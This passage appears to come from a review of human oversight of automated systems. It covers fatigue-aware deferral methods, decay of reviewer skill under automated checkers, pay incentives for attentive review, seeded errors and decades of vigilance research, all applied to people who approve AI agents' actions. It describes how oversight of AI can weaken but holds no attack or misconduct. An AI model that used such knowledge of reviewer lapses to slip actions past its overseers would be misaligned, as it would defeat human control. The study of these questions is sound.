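Both versions of the rule count every error equally, which suits image labelling better than safety. If 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, a program that allows everything is 99% accurate, while a reviewer who catches 9 of the dangerous actions and wrongly refuses 20 safe ones is 97.9% accurate. If the system can't tell these actions apart in advance, the standard rule selects the program, even though it catches none of the dangerous actions. A safety version has to weight errors by how serious they are, as Turan does by assigning a penalty of 50 for allowing an action that should be blocked and 1 for a needless escalation.

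### FALCON, which counts the expert's workload

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method in which the expert's accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already sent them. This workload, ρ, starts each session at zero and goes up by one with every case the expert handles. Cases that the AI handles leave it unchanged.

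At first the expert warms up, and accuracy rises from w₀ to a peak:

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(ρ / ρ_peak)².

After the workload passes ρ_peak, accuracy declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − ρ_mid)]).

Here ρ_mid is the workload at which the decline is half complete, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 images, the expert's accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% after five cases, and is still close to 95% after 50. It then falls to about 73% after 100 cases and about 50% after 150. A classifier that is right 65% of the time would be more accurate than this expert after about 108 cases.

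Under the time-dependent rule, the system only has to determine whether it or the expert is more likely to be right about the current case. Under FALCON's assumptions, sending the expert a case lowers the expert's accuracy on every later one, so the system may do better by classifying a moderately hard image itself and saving the expert for a harder one. Zhang and colleagues treat the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of choices in which each choice affects the next, with upper and lower limits on the share of cases the expert receives. They train the system by trial and error over many simulated sessions.

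They compared FALCON with four existing methods on four sets of images. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over different divisions of the work, from all human to all AI. FALCON came first on all four sets, by 0.9 to 3.0 points over the best alternative. The largest gain came on Cifar100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, where the researchers also varied how quickly the simulated expert tired:

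| Simulated expert | FALCON | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

In this comparison the researchers trained and tested each method on the same fatigue pattern. When they instead trained on a broad range of patterns, FALCON's lead was 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points. These results fit the crossing argument. On Cifar100 the classifier alone scores 65%, while the tired experts used in the main comparison fall to between 40% and 50%, so there is a lot to gain from ceasing to ask them at the right time.

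These tests used formulas to simulate the experts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the formula with a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, whose detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, FALCON still did best. But they applied that curve to slides of colon tissue, and the simulated expert made mistakes at random. Images that a pathologist would find difficult were no harder or more tiring for it than easy ones.

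FALCON needs correct labels for training, but in use it needs only the image and a count of the cases sent to the expert. That would make it easy to install. However, because it gets no information on whether the expert was right, it can't detect a reviewer who tires much faster than in the curves it trained on.

### Inferring reliability from recent answers

Mou and colleagues try to close that gap. Their system uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from each case to the next. For each case, the network receives the image and whether the expert was right the last time the outcome was known. They also built a simpler version that receives no feedback and learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session.

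For one test, the researchers took accuracy curves from three people who had each labelled 200 small photographs, chosen because their accuracy drifted. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered. The third improved, declined late in the session and partly recovered. Large declines were rare on this short and easy task. Only 18 of 2,571 annotators lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session.

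| Annotator's pattern | Standard deferral | With the recurrent network | Gain when replaying real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late collapse | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| Lapse and recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| Rise, decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The first two columns of results come from simulated experts who followed the annotators' curves. For the last column, the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, which makes it the best evidence here that the method works on human mistakes. The third gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The other two depend on curves that the researchers had estimated from those same 200 answers, so the system's training already contained the timing of each lapse. The researchers would not have such a curve for a new reviewer.

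Feedback made little difference. Withholding it entirely lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the advantage came from the learned timetable. Feedback helped more when the expert did something unexpected. It added between 0.2 and 0.6 points when the researchers introduced a 15-point drop lasting five cases. When they made sessions longer than those used in training, the recurrent version did up to 1.6 points worse than standard deferral for one annotator, while the simpler version still did better than standard deferral.

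A second test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist whose performance declined through each working day, with a partial recovery at midday. The recurrent network raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. (AUROC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random case with the condition than to one without it.) In what they call a stress test, the researchers had doubled the swings within each day and then multiplied them by six. They explain that the drift before the second increase would not have changed the deferral decisions. This suggests that for some experts a modest daily decline is no reason to route cases differently.

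The two methods also differ in what causes the expert's decline. In FALCON, the expert declines only by reviewing cases, and idle time has no effect. The simulations by Mou and colleagues tie the decline only to position in the session, so the expert gets worse even if the system escalates nothing. Their results are therefore little evidence about whether escalating fewer cases keeps a reviewer fresh.

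### Rest

Neither Turan's reviewer nor FALCON's recovers during a session. Zhang and colleagues left out recovery to isolate the effect of the deferral decisions, and reset the expert between sessions to represent a night's sleep. This assumption has a large effect on the best escalation rate. Suppose Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 could take a break after every 25 actions and return fully restored. Five blocks would cover all 125 actions, the reviewer would miss nothing, and the best escalation rate would be 100%. Real breaks presumably restore people only partly, which would put the best rate between the no-recovery rate and 100%.

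Control engineers have studied recovery for longer. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) models an operator whose speed depends on utilisation, a measure of how busy they have recently been. Utilisation rises while the operator works and falls while they are idle. *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) describes a policy that Savla and Frazzoli derived from this kind of model, in which the system releases a new task only when utilisation is below a threshold. For tasks of equal size arriving at regular intervals, this lets the operator keep up with the highest possible rate of work. The model covers only speed, so it can't be used to estimate a detection rate, but the same idea would lead a designer to space out an agent's requests before reducing their number.

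Cutting the number of escalations too far might even make the reviewer less reliable. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) assumes that an operator performs worse when utilisation is too low or too high, following the Yerkes-Dodson law from psychology. If that holds for reviewers, r(ℓ) first rises and then falls. FALCON's warm-up phase captures a little of this at the start of a session, but its expert can't return to that initial state after a quiet period.

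### Knowing who was right

The methods also need correct answers to judge experts against. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that "expert reliability can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth". Some tasks, such as the forecasting problems in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026), provide one because the true value always arrives later, whoever made the forecast. The system in that paper can therefore keep checking its own forecasts. It also uses a consulted expert's forecast to update its estimates for experts it didn't consult.

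An approval gate provides much less evidence of whether a decision was right. If a reviewer allows an action that exposes customer data, the harm may surface months later or never. Saketos and colleagues get around this by assuming that the expert is always right and using the expert's answer as the label. With a reviewer who tires, that would be circular, because every mistaken approval would be recorded as correct and the reviewer's measured accuracy would stay at 100%.

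Reviewers may sometimes disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Because these were personas, it is uncertain how much real people would disagree, but a system that learned from the cautious reviewer would record many of the pragmatic one's approvals as signs of declining reliability.

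Even when feedback is good, the system receives it only for the cases it sends to the expert. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has nearly stopped deferring can't detect that the expert has recovered. They suggest sending occasional cases to check. At an approval gate, those cases could be seeded errors.

### When the software can't take over

Sparing a tired reviewer helps only if something else handles the case well. In learning to defer, the classifier takes the case instead, so choosing between the two depends on an accurate estimate of the classifier's reliability. If the classifier's stated confidence is 85% on cases where it is right only 60% of the time, the system will bypass a reviewer whose accuracy has fallen to 70%, even though the reviewer is the better choice. Mou and colleagues warn that taking cases away from a declining expert can weaken human oversight if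 the model is wrong, and say that experts should remain able to override it.

Software at an approval gate may be a poor substitute for the reviewer on the very cases it escalates. In Turan's data, the scoring software could catch every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly all the safe ones. Turan's system can only allow an action or ask the reviewer, so every action it doesn't escalate goes ahead without human review. A real system could also refuse the action or hold it until a rested reviewer is available. Holding a request to delete a folder until the next morning delays it by a night, but if the deletion can't be undone, that delay may be less harmful than approval by a tired reviewer or by the software.

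## Models of skill that must be maintained before it is needed

A reviewer can recover from tiredness overnight but may need months of practice to regain a lost skill. An organisation that wants the skill available in an emergency has to pay to maintain it while its automated tools are working and the skill seems unnecessary. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this decision. In its opening example, a company's staff review changes to an important piece of software, and an automated checker does much of the detailed work. Then the checker goes down, or the software changes so much that the checker no longer covers part of it. Under company policy, experienced staff will then check the changes themselves, but whether they can do so depends on how much practice and training they have had since the checker was introduced.

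### Adding up the evidence

Gan and Gan treat skill as a stock that decays and needs topping up:

next period's skill = q × this period's skill + what practice and training add.

Here q is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. The model doesn't fix the length of a period, which could be a week or a year. In the main illustration q is 0.85, so a team that stopped all practice and training would lose almost half its skill in four periods.

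They measure skill through sensitivity, d′. When sources of evidence are independent, their squared sensitivities add:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker.

The baseline is what someone without specialist training could contribute, which Gan and Gan set at 0.25. The squares add for the same reason that averaging independent measurements is more precise than relying on one. Each new source reduces the noise in the combined judgement, and d′ is the distance between good and bad cases divided by that noise.

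Suppose a team has a skill of 2.46 and is allowed to wrongly reject 5% of acceptable changes. Without the checker, its d′ is the square root of 2.71, or about 1.65, and it catches half of the errors. With a checker that adds 6.25 to the 2.71, d′ rises to 2.99 and the team catches 91%.

This sum is too optimistic if the sources overlap, as when the reviewer and the checker rely on the same faulty reference document.

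### Why a better checker makes human skill less valuable

The same team gains much less from extra skill when it has a good checker. Under the formula, one more unit of skill has these effects:

| Checker's contribution to d′² | Errors caught now | Errors caught with one more unit of skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61% | 11 points |
| 2.25 | 72% | 79% | 7 points |
| 6.25 | 91% | 93% | 2 points |
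| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

The strongest checker leaves almost no errors for a more skilled reviewer to catch. The unit of skill needs the same upkeep in every row, so the case for maintaining it weakens as the checker improves. The team would still gain 11 points from that skill whenever the checker was down, but this adds little on average if the checker is rarely down.

This pattern holds at every level of evidence as long as the team may reject more than about 2.3% of acceptable cases. Under a stricter limit, skill and checker can be complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. A poorly informed team then needs such strong evidence to object that a little evidence by itself achieves almost nothing. At a 1% limit, an untrained reviewer catches 3.4% of errors. One unit of skill raises that to 11.3%, a gain of about 8 points. If the reviewer also has a weak checker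 that contributes one unit, the same skill raises the rate from 11.3% to 20.4%, a gain of about 9 points.

Improving a checker can give an organisation a reason to invest more in human skill only while the person and checker together catch fewer than half of the errors. Gan and Gan prove that if an untrained person and the checker together already catch at least half, improving the checker never gives the organisation such a reason, however strict the limit on false alarms.

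Some tools might also be complements because interpreting their output takes expertise. The additive formula excludes such tools. An organisation could look for this effect by testing whether a tool raises d′² more for skilled reviewers than for unskilled ones.

### Three organisations whose checker fails

Gan and Gan then let three simulated organisations choose how much practice and training to pay for. The organisations differ only in how good their checkers are. Each organisation's checker works for a long time, then fails for 30 periods.

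| | Less informative checker | Intermediate checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After one period without it | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| After five periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
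| After ten periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker has the best record until the checker fails. Its reviewers then catch 21.5% of errors, not much better than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. They start rebuilding their skill at once, and after ten periods the gap between them and reviewers at the organisation with the weakest checker has shrunk from 53 percentage points to 6. The damage in the meantime depends on the length of a period. If a period is a month, they spend most of a year catching noticeably fewer errors than the other organisation's reviewers.

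Each organisation in this simulation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. It chooses the policy with the lowest total expected cost, counting harm, training and the work that practice slows down. The checker is out of action a fifth of the time, but failures come in long spells, and a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period. During failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest. Failures are rare enough that the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors over a long history, 8.8% compared with 15.0%.

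Reminding such an organisation of the danger would achieve nothing, because its managers have already taken it into account. They would keep more skill only if it became cheaper to maintain or if somebody required it. Carelessness and weak accountability can make matters worse. If the organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm from its errors, it lets skill fall from 2.46 to 0.57, and its detection rate at the start of a failure drops from 50% to 23%.

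The illustration's parameters, including the cost of training and the 15% loss per period, are invented. It shows that a better checker can leave a much weaker fallback, but it can't be used to estimate how far a real team's skill would fall.

The value of skill also depends on how failures are spread over time. Two checkers may each be down for 20% of the time, and so have the same uptime figure in a supplier's contract, while one fails in scattered single periods and the other in long stretches. When failures are scattered, a failure today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow, so the organisation has no more reason to train during a failure than at any other time. With the intermediate checker, a first unit of skill is then always worth 2.46 (in the model's units of cost). When failures last, a failure today makes one tomorrow likely, and the same unit is worth 4.38 during a failure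 and 1.98 while the checker works.

### How large a reserve to hold

Training that begins when the checker fails cannot help with decisions made before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan work out how much skill an organisation must already have to get through that interval.

In their example, reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first contributes four periods after the failure. Existing skill has to cover the decision made when the checker fails and the decisions in the next three periods. If the team starts with a skill of K, it has K for the first decision, then 0.9K, 0.81K and 0.729K. The last is the smallest, so the team always has the skill it needs if

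0.729K ≥ need, or K ≥ need / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372 × need.

A team that starts with exactly the skill it needs will be short from the next period onwards. In general, for a survival rate q and a delay of L periods,

K ≥ need / q^(L−1).

The required starting stock grows quickly with the delay. At the same rate of loss, a twelve-period delay requires a stock about 3.2 times the need.

Training already in progress reduces the reserve an organisation needs. If trainees will add 0.2 of the needed skill one period after the failure, the starting requirement drops from 1.372 to about 1.15. It also drops if reviewers regain skill by checking cases unaided during the failure, or if the organisation can bring in qualified people from outside. An organisation that can safely suspend the service until the checker returns may need no reserve.

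The skill needed depends on the detection rate the organisation wants. Catching 90% of errors without a checker, while rejecting 5% of acceptable cases, requires a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Squaring this and subtracting the baseline gives a skill of 8.31. Multiplying by 1.372 gives 11.4, which is enough to catch about 96% of errors. So reviewers who must still catch 90% at the end of the interval need to catch about 96% at the start. The calculation doesn't depend on why the skill faded or on the simulated organisations' choices.

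### A minimum detection rate, and what it costs

An organisation that minimises expected loss weighs each possible failure by its probability, so it holds less skill in reserve as failures become rarer. An organisation that guarantees a minimum detection rate must be able to meet it whenever a failure happens, so the skill it needs doesn't depend on how likely failures are. A fully accountable organisation that has minimised its expected loss may still fall well below that minimum rate.

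Gan and Gan calculate the cost of guaranteeing that reviewers catch at least 50% of errors during any failure:

| Checker | Lowest expected cost per period | Extra cost of the 50% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| More informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

With the two weaker checkers, the lowest-cost policy already meets the floor. With the strongest checker, meeting the floor raises the cost by about 15%, to 0.807, which is still well below the cost with the intermediate checker. In this illustration, then, the organisation could adopt the better tool and still have a dependable fallback by spending part of the saving on skill.

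A floor on the share of errors caught is also useful when failures are rare, because an organisation may have had too few to estimate how likely they are. Some events both disable the checker and introduce errors, as a major software change might. An organisation that assumes errors are equally common at all times would then maintain too little skill, while the floor does not depend on that assumption.

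Accepting more false alarms can substitute for some of the skill. If reviewers may reject 20% of acceptable cases during a failure instead of 5%, they catch more errors with the same d′:

| | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the team with the intermediate checker | 50.0% | 78.9% |
| Caught by the team with the more informative checker | 21.5% | 50.6% |
| Skill required to catch 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |

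So the organisation that keeps almost no skill could reach the 50% floor, though only barely, by telling its reviewers to be more suspicious. Reviewers would then hold up 200 of every 1,000 acceptable changes instead of 50, and somebody would have to deal with the extra 150 later. That is manageable for a few days if the changes can wait. During a long failure, the backlog, which the model does not account for, could become a serious problem in itself.

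### Paying to keep workers involved

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation loses interest in human skill because its checker gets better at finding errors. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study an AI system that does the work itself, with a worker who takes over when it fails. They distinguish the system's capability (how well it performs when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). A firm chooses how much of the work to give the worker. Giving work to a worker who is less productive than the AI lowers output today but maintains the worker's skill for later.

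Their workers lose skill when the AI does the work, and learn by staying involved and occasionally having to take over. If γ is the rate of loss, φ the rate of learning and π the probability that the AI fails, skill holds steady when the share of work routed through the worker is

h = γ / (φπ + γ).

As the AI fails less often (π falls), workers get fewer chances to practise taking over, so the firm has to involve them in more of the routine work to compensate (h rises). *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies this result to radiology and concludes that a department's radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the software.

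That figure depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers what happens if checking a correct output teaches something. With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, values that Singh and colleagues use in one of their examples, the difference is large:

| How often the AI fails | Share of work needed if only failures teach | Share needed if correct outputs teach half as much |
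|---|---|---|
| 35% | 63% | 47% |
| 10% | 86% | 52% |
| 1% | 98% | 54% |

The required share still rises in the last column, but only slightly. A department could probably accept 54%, but at 98% it would have little reason to buy the software. Before accepting the more alarming result, one would want to know how much a radiologist learns from reading a scan that the AI has read correctly.

A firm whose workers can't leave also has less reason to pay for skill as the AI becomes more reliable, because it will need the fallback less often. Maintaining skill therefore takes more effort just as the firm's interest in it declines. Such a firm spends most on its least skilled workers and raises their skill only to the point where they can usefully take over. Improving the AI's future capability, unlike improving its reliability, doesn't affect this choice. This is the main difference from Gan and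 Gan's model, where reviewers contribute evidence even while the checker works.

When firms compete for workers, they can use hands-on work to attract them, because skill is portable and workers may prefer an employer who lets them build it. Singh and colleagues show that this can shift a firm's investment towards its more skilled workers. But a rival can also hire workers that another firm has trained. In one of their examples, one of two identical firms builds skill while the other doesn't, and the second earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465).

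In the model, workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill automatically, so it cannot represent an expert who outperforms the software and then declines from lack of practice. This matters for oversight because the senior radiologist who audits other doctors' readings may well be such an expert.

### Paying for attention

A reviewer who still has the skill may have little reason to use it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe this problem in their 2025 paper, "The Human-AI Contracting Paradox". According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay required for consistent checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers must put effort into checking outputs that are almost always correct.

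In an invented example, checking an item takes a reviewer effort worth $1 and catches 80% of errors. The firm can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum bonus rises to $125 if the AI is wrong 1% of the time and to $1,250 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The firm also pays the bonus on nearly every item, because nearly every item is correct whether or not the reviewer checked it.

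*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves in general that if pay depends only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate p approaches zero. For simple bonuses, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes might slow the growth but can't prevent it, and paying based on random spot checks doesn't help either.

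Some assumptions behind these results are doubtful for professional reviewers. One is that payments can't be negative, which rules out fines. A doctor who could lose a licence over a missed tumour faces something like a very large fine, so the hospital may not need to offer an enormous bonus. Another is that reviewers care only about money and effort. Wharton asserts that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That may be true, but a model of purely self-interested reviewers can't establish it.

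A firm could respond by giving up review and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Wharton's summary lists both as rational choices. It also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon adds that making inspection quicker or easier helps. In the invented example, a tool that halved the effort of checking would halve the bonus.

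Yin and colleagues propose seeded errors instead. Suppose the firm plants a known error in 5% of items and pays the reviewer $25 for each one caught. If a check catches 80% of planted errors, checking an item earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25, or $1, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. This works only if reviewers cannot recognise a planted error without doing the check, so they suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which look exactly like natural ones.

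### What nobody has measured

To apply the reserve rule to people who review AI output, an organisation would need to know their unaided d′², the share of skill they lose per month, how long new training takes to become effective, and how much skill a given amount of practice adds. No study has measured these together for AI review. The rate of loss is the most serious gap because the reserve depends heavily on it. If reviewers lost 2% of their skill per period instead of 10%, the four-period reserve would be 1.06 times the need instead of 1.37 times.

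The nearest evidence comes from medicine and aviation. Doctors detected fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI assistance was introduced, and pilots with more recent flying practice flew better manually, but neither finding shows how quickly reviewers lose skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study, with no comparison group, in which people became less accurate at judging new claims unaided. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews the recent experiments on AI assistance and concludes that none can replace a delayed test of whether people can still verify claims without help.

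Even a careful test may be too imprecise to show a gradual loss. With 100 errors and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′² at about 0.8 for reviewers like those with the intermediate checker. Such a test can distinguish their current 2.71 from the 8.56 needed to catch 90% of errors, but it can't detect the 0.37 they would lose in one period without practice. Detecting a loss of that size by averaging across reviewers would take roughly 40 of them, each tested twice.

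The proposed study is a staggered rollout, known in medical research as a stepped-wedge trial. A company would give a checking tool to its teams in random order, so at any time some teams would have used it longer than others and some would not have it yet. Researchers would measure everyone's skill before the rollout, then record how much practice and training each team got. Periodically, they would take the tool away and test people on new cases with known answers, adding seeded errors where natural ones were too rare. Because the order is random, differences between early and late adopters could not simply reflect which teams most wanted the tool. The analysis would also adjust for calendar time, since more teams have the tool as the rollout proceeds.

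Some teams, chosen by a separate random assignment, would get extra training to test whether it could replace the lost practice. If unaided detection stayed level even in teams that practised much less, the assumed loss of skill would be too large for that task. If unaided detection fell only in the teams without extra training, that would support both the model and extra training as a remedy. If the tests also showed that the tool and the reviewers miss the same errors, their squared sensitivities shouldn't be added.

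Persuading a company to delay giving the tool to some teams may be the hardest part of such a study. Researchers can compare users with teams that have never used the tool only until the last team receives it, so if skill fades over years, some teams would have to go without a useful product for that long.

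## Laboratory and reading-room studies of attention and reliance on automation

Models of a reviewer who tires assume that attention declines over time. Psychologists have measured such declines since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more the longer they watched.

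### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth published his best-known results in 1948, in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. Each observer sat alone and watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. Occasionally the pointer made a double jump, and the observer had to press a key. There were 12 double jumps in each half-hour, among nearly 1,800 ordinary steps. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell as follows:

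| Half-hour | Double jumps detected |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 74% |
| Third | 73% |
| Fourth | 72% |

Almost all of the loss came between the first and second half-hours. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies and found a similar time course. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

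Teichner had a low opinion of these studies because most gave observers little practice and did not establish how many signals they could detect when fresh. Some observers did better during the watch than in the test before it. Many later experiments have confirmed the decline, but its shape varies from person to person. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), the smooth curves that describe a group's average seldom fit individuals well. A deferral model that relies on an average fatigue curve may therefore stop consulting one reviewer too early and another too late.

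Mackworth also tried changing the conditions, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. A telephone message an hour into the watch, urging the observer to try harder, also improved performance sharply. Telling observers beforehand to expect more signals at a particular time had no effect. The telephone message helped without giving observers any rest, so at least some of them could still see the double jumps but were no longer reporting them.

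### Why attention declines

One explanation for the decline is that monitoring is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. In support of this, several experiments found steeper declines on more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse.

The opposite explanation is that monitoring is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. People report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and in some experiments making the task more varied or engaging improved performance. A third explanation is that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal, the body's general alertness, and that a monotonous task lets them sink below it.

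These accounts have conflicting implications for a programmer who approves an agent's actions all afternoon. Sending fewer requests should help if reviewing depletes the programmer, but could make things worse if the programmer is bored.

Experiments that make the task more complex have produced conflicting results. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes one study in which detection fell from the first signal when people watched three displays instead of one. It also describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. A more recent experiment found a decline under low and high mental load but not under moderate load. This fits the arousal account, but according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the pattern does not always replicate.

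The resource-control account is an attempt to combine these findings. It holds that people have as much mental capacity at the end of a watch as at the start, but become less able or less willing to keep it on the task. That would explain the effect of Mackworth's phone call. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) doubt that any single explanation will cover every case. They expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task.

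### Lost ability or a stricter criterion

Signal detection theory separates a loss of sensitivity (d′) from a stricter criterion, which means the observer demands more evidence before reporting a signal, though it does not settle the underlying cause. Both changes lower the detection rate, but lost sensitivity tends to raise the false-alarm rate, while a stricter criterion lowers it.

Early studies disagreed about whether detections declined over time because of a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity. Parasuraman (1979) found that the criterion became stricter in every condition of an experiment with sounds, but that sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute, and listeners had to compare each one with their memory of the standard sound. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that measured sensitivity fell in the great majority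 of conditions, including many with slower tasks.

Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact, because observers in these experiments give so few false alarms. Suppose an observer catches 15 of 20 signals and gives one false alarm in 100 other events, which gives a d′ of 3.0. The observer then becomes stricter about reporting signals, with no loss of ability, and catches 10 of 20. The true false-alarm rate drops to about 0.1%, so the next 100 other events will probably produce no false alarms. Because d′ is undefined when the false-alarm rate is zero, researchers often substitute half a false alarm, or 0.5%. The calculated d′ then falls to 2.6, although the observer's ability has not changed.

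To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional decoys, words for animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. In responses to the targets and decoys alone, people's criterion for responding became stricter over time, but their sensitivity did not fall. Other researchers disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate consider it unwarranted to rule out a loss of sensitivity in all monitoring tasks.

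A newer method varies how obvious the signals are. An observer who has lost sensitivity makes more mistakes on signals near the borderline, while one who has become stricter needs a stronger signal before responding. An observer whose attention has lapsed misses even the most obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found all three changes with this method. Later studies using it found stricter criteria and more lapses but no reliable loss of sensitivity. Approval requests usually arrive much more slowly than 30 a minute, so a reviewer at an approval gate is also likelier to become stricter or have lapses than to lose sensitivity.

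The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Reminding a reviewer of what is at stake may help if they have come to need more convincing before they flag an action, but it helps much less with lapses of attention. Suppose the fresh reviewer from the opening section, who catches 90 of 100 dangerous actions, starts approving 45% of requests without looking. They now catch about 50. Even if they flagged every request they read, they would catch only about 55, so they need a break or an interruption more than a warning. A reviewer who can no longer tell dangerous actions from safe ones would need clearer evidence about each action, or someone else to do the review.

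An organisation that records only the detection rate cannot tell which of these has happened. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same criticism of much vigilance research and recommend tasks that produce enough false alarms to measure. Tests of AI reviewers would therefore include acceptable actions that look suspicious as well as dangerous ones that look harmless.

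### Judging numbers and symbols

Watching a pointer is not much like reading an agent's plan. Experiments in which people judge numbers or symbols are somewhat closer to AI review, and their results vary much more than those of pointer-watching experiments.

In one such experiment, reported in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked online participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four new three-digit numbers representing activity on four servers. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, but both varied so much that a single number was weak evidence. Participants had to judge the four numbers together and press a key if they thought the activity was malicious, which it was 20% of the time.

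The session lasted 12 minutes. Among the 180 participants whose data the researchers analysed, the detection rate was about one percentage point lower in the last four minutes than in the first four, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. The researchers' model suggested that lapses of attention rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, but that participants partly made up for this by getting slightly better at estimating the average of the four numbers.

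The participants' criterion did not change, perhaps because the instructions had told them that malicious activity usually produced values above 500. They could remember that number instead of relying on their sense of what looked unusual. A written rule such as "refuse any deletion outside the project folder" might keep an approval reviewer's criterion stable in the same way, although this experiment did not test that.

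Other experiments with digits found different patterns. When Warm and colleagues (1984) asked people to spot pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, detection fell over time. Detection rose when a more complicated rule also required the digits to add up to between 4 and 14. Loeb and colleagues (1987) failed to reproduce the rise. In an experiment by Claypoole and colleagues (2019), detection fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

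The rarity of the targets may explain part of the difference. Targets made up 20% of cases in the experiment by Gyles and colleagues, at most 10% in Warm's and at most 2% in Claypoole's. But the tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rarity. The tasks also did not let people stop and investigate, whereas a reviewer who is unsure about an agent's request can usually open the file. Whether they do so may matter more than how well they judge what is on the screen.

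### Rare errors

Other experiments have varied rarity directly. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, in an imitation of baggage screening. The more rarely a tool appeared, the more often people missed it:

| Images containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
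|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

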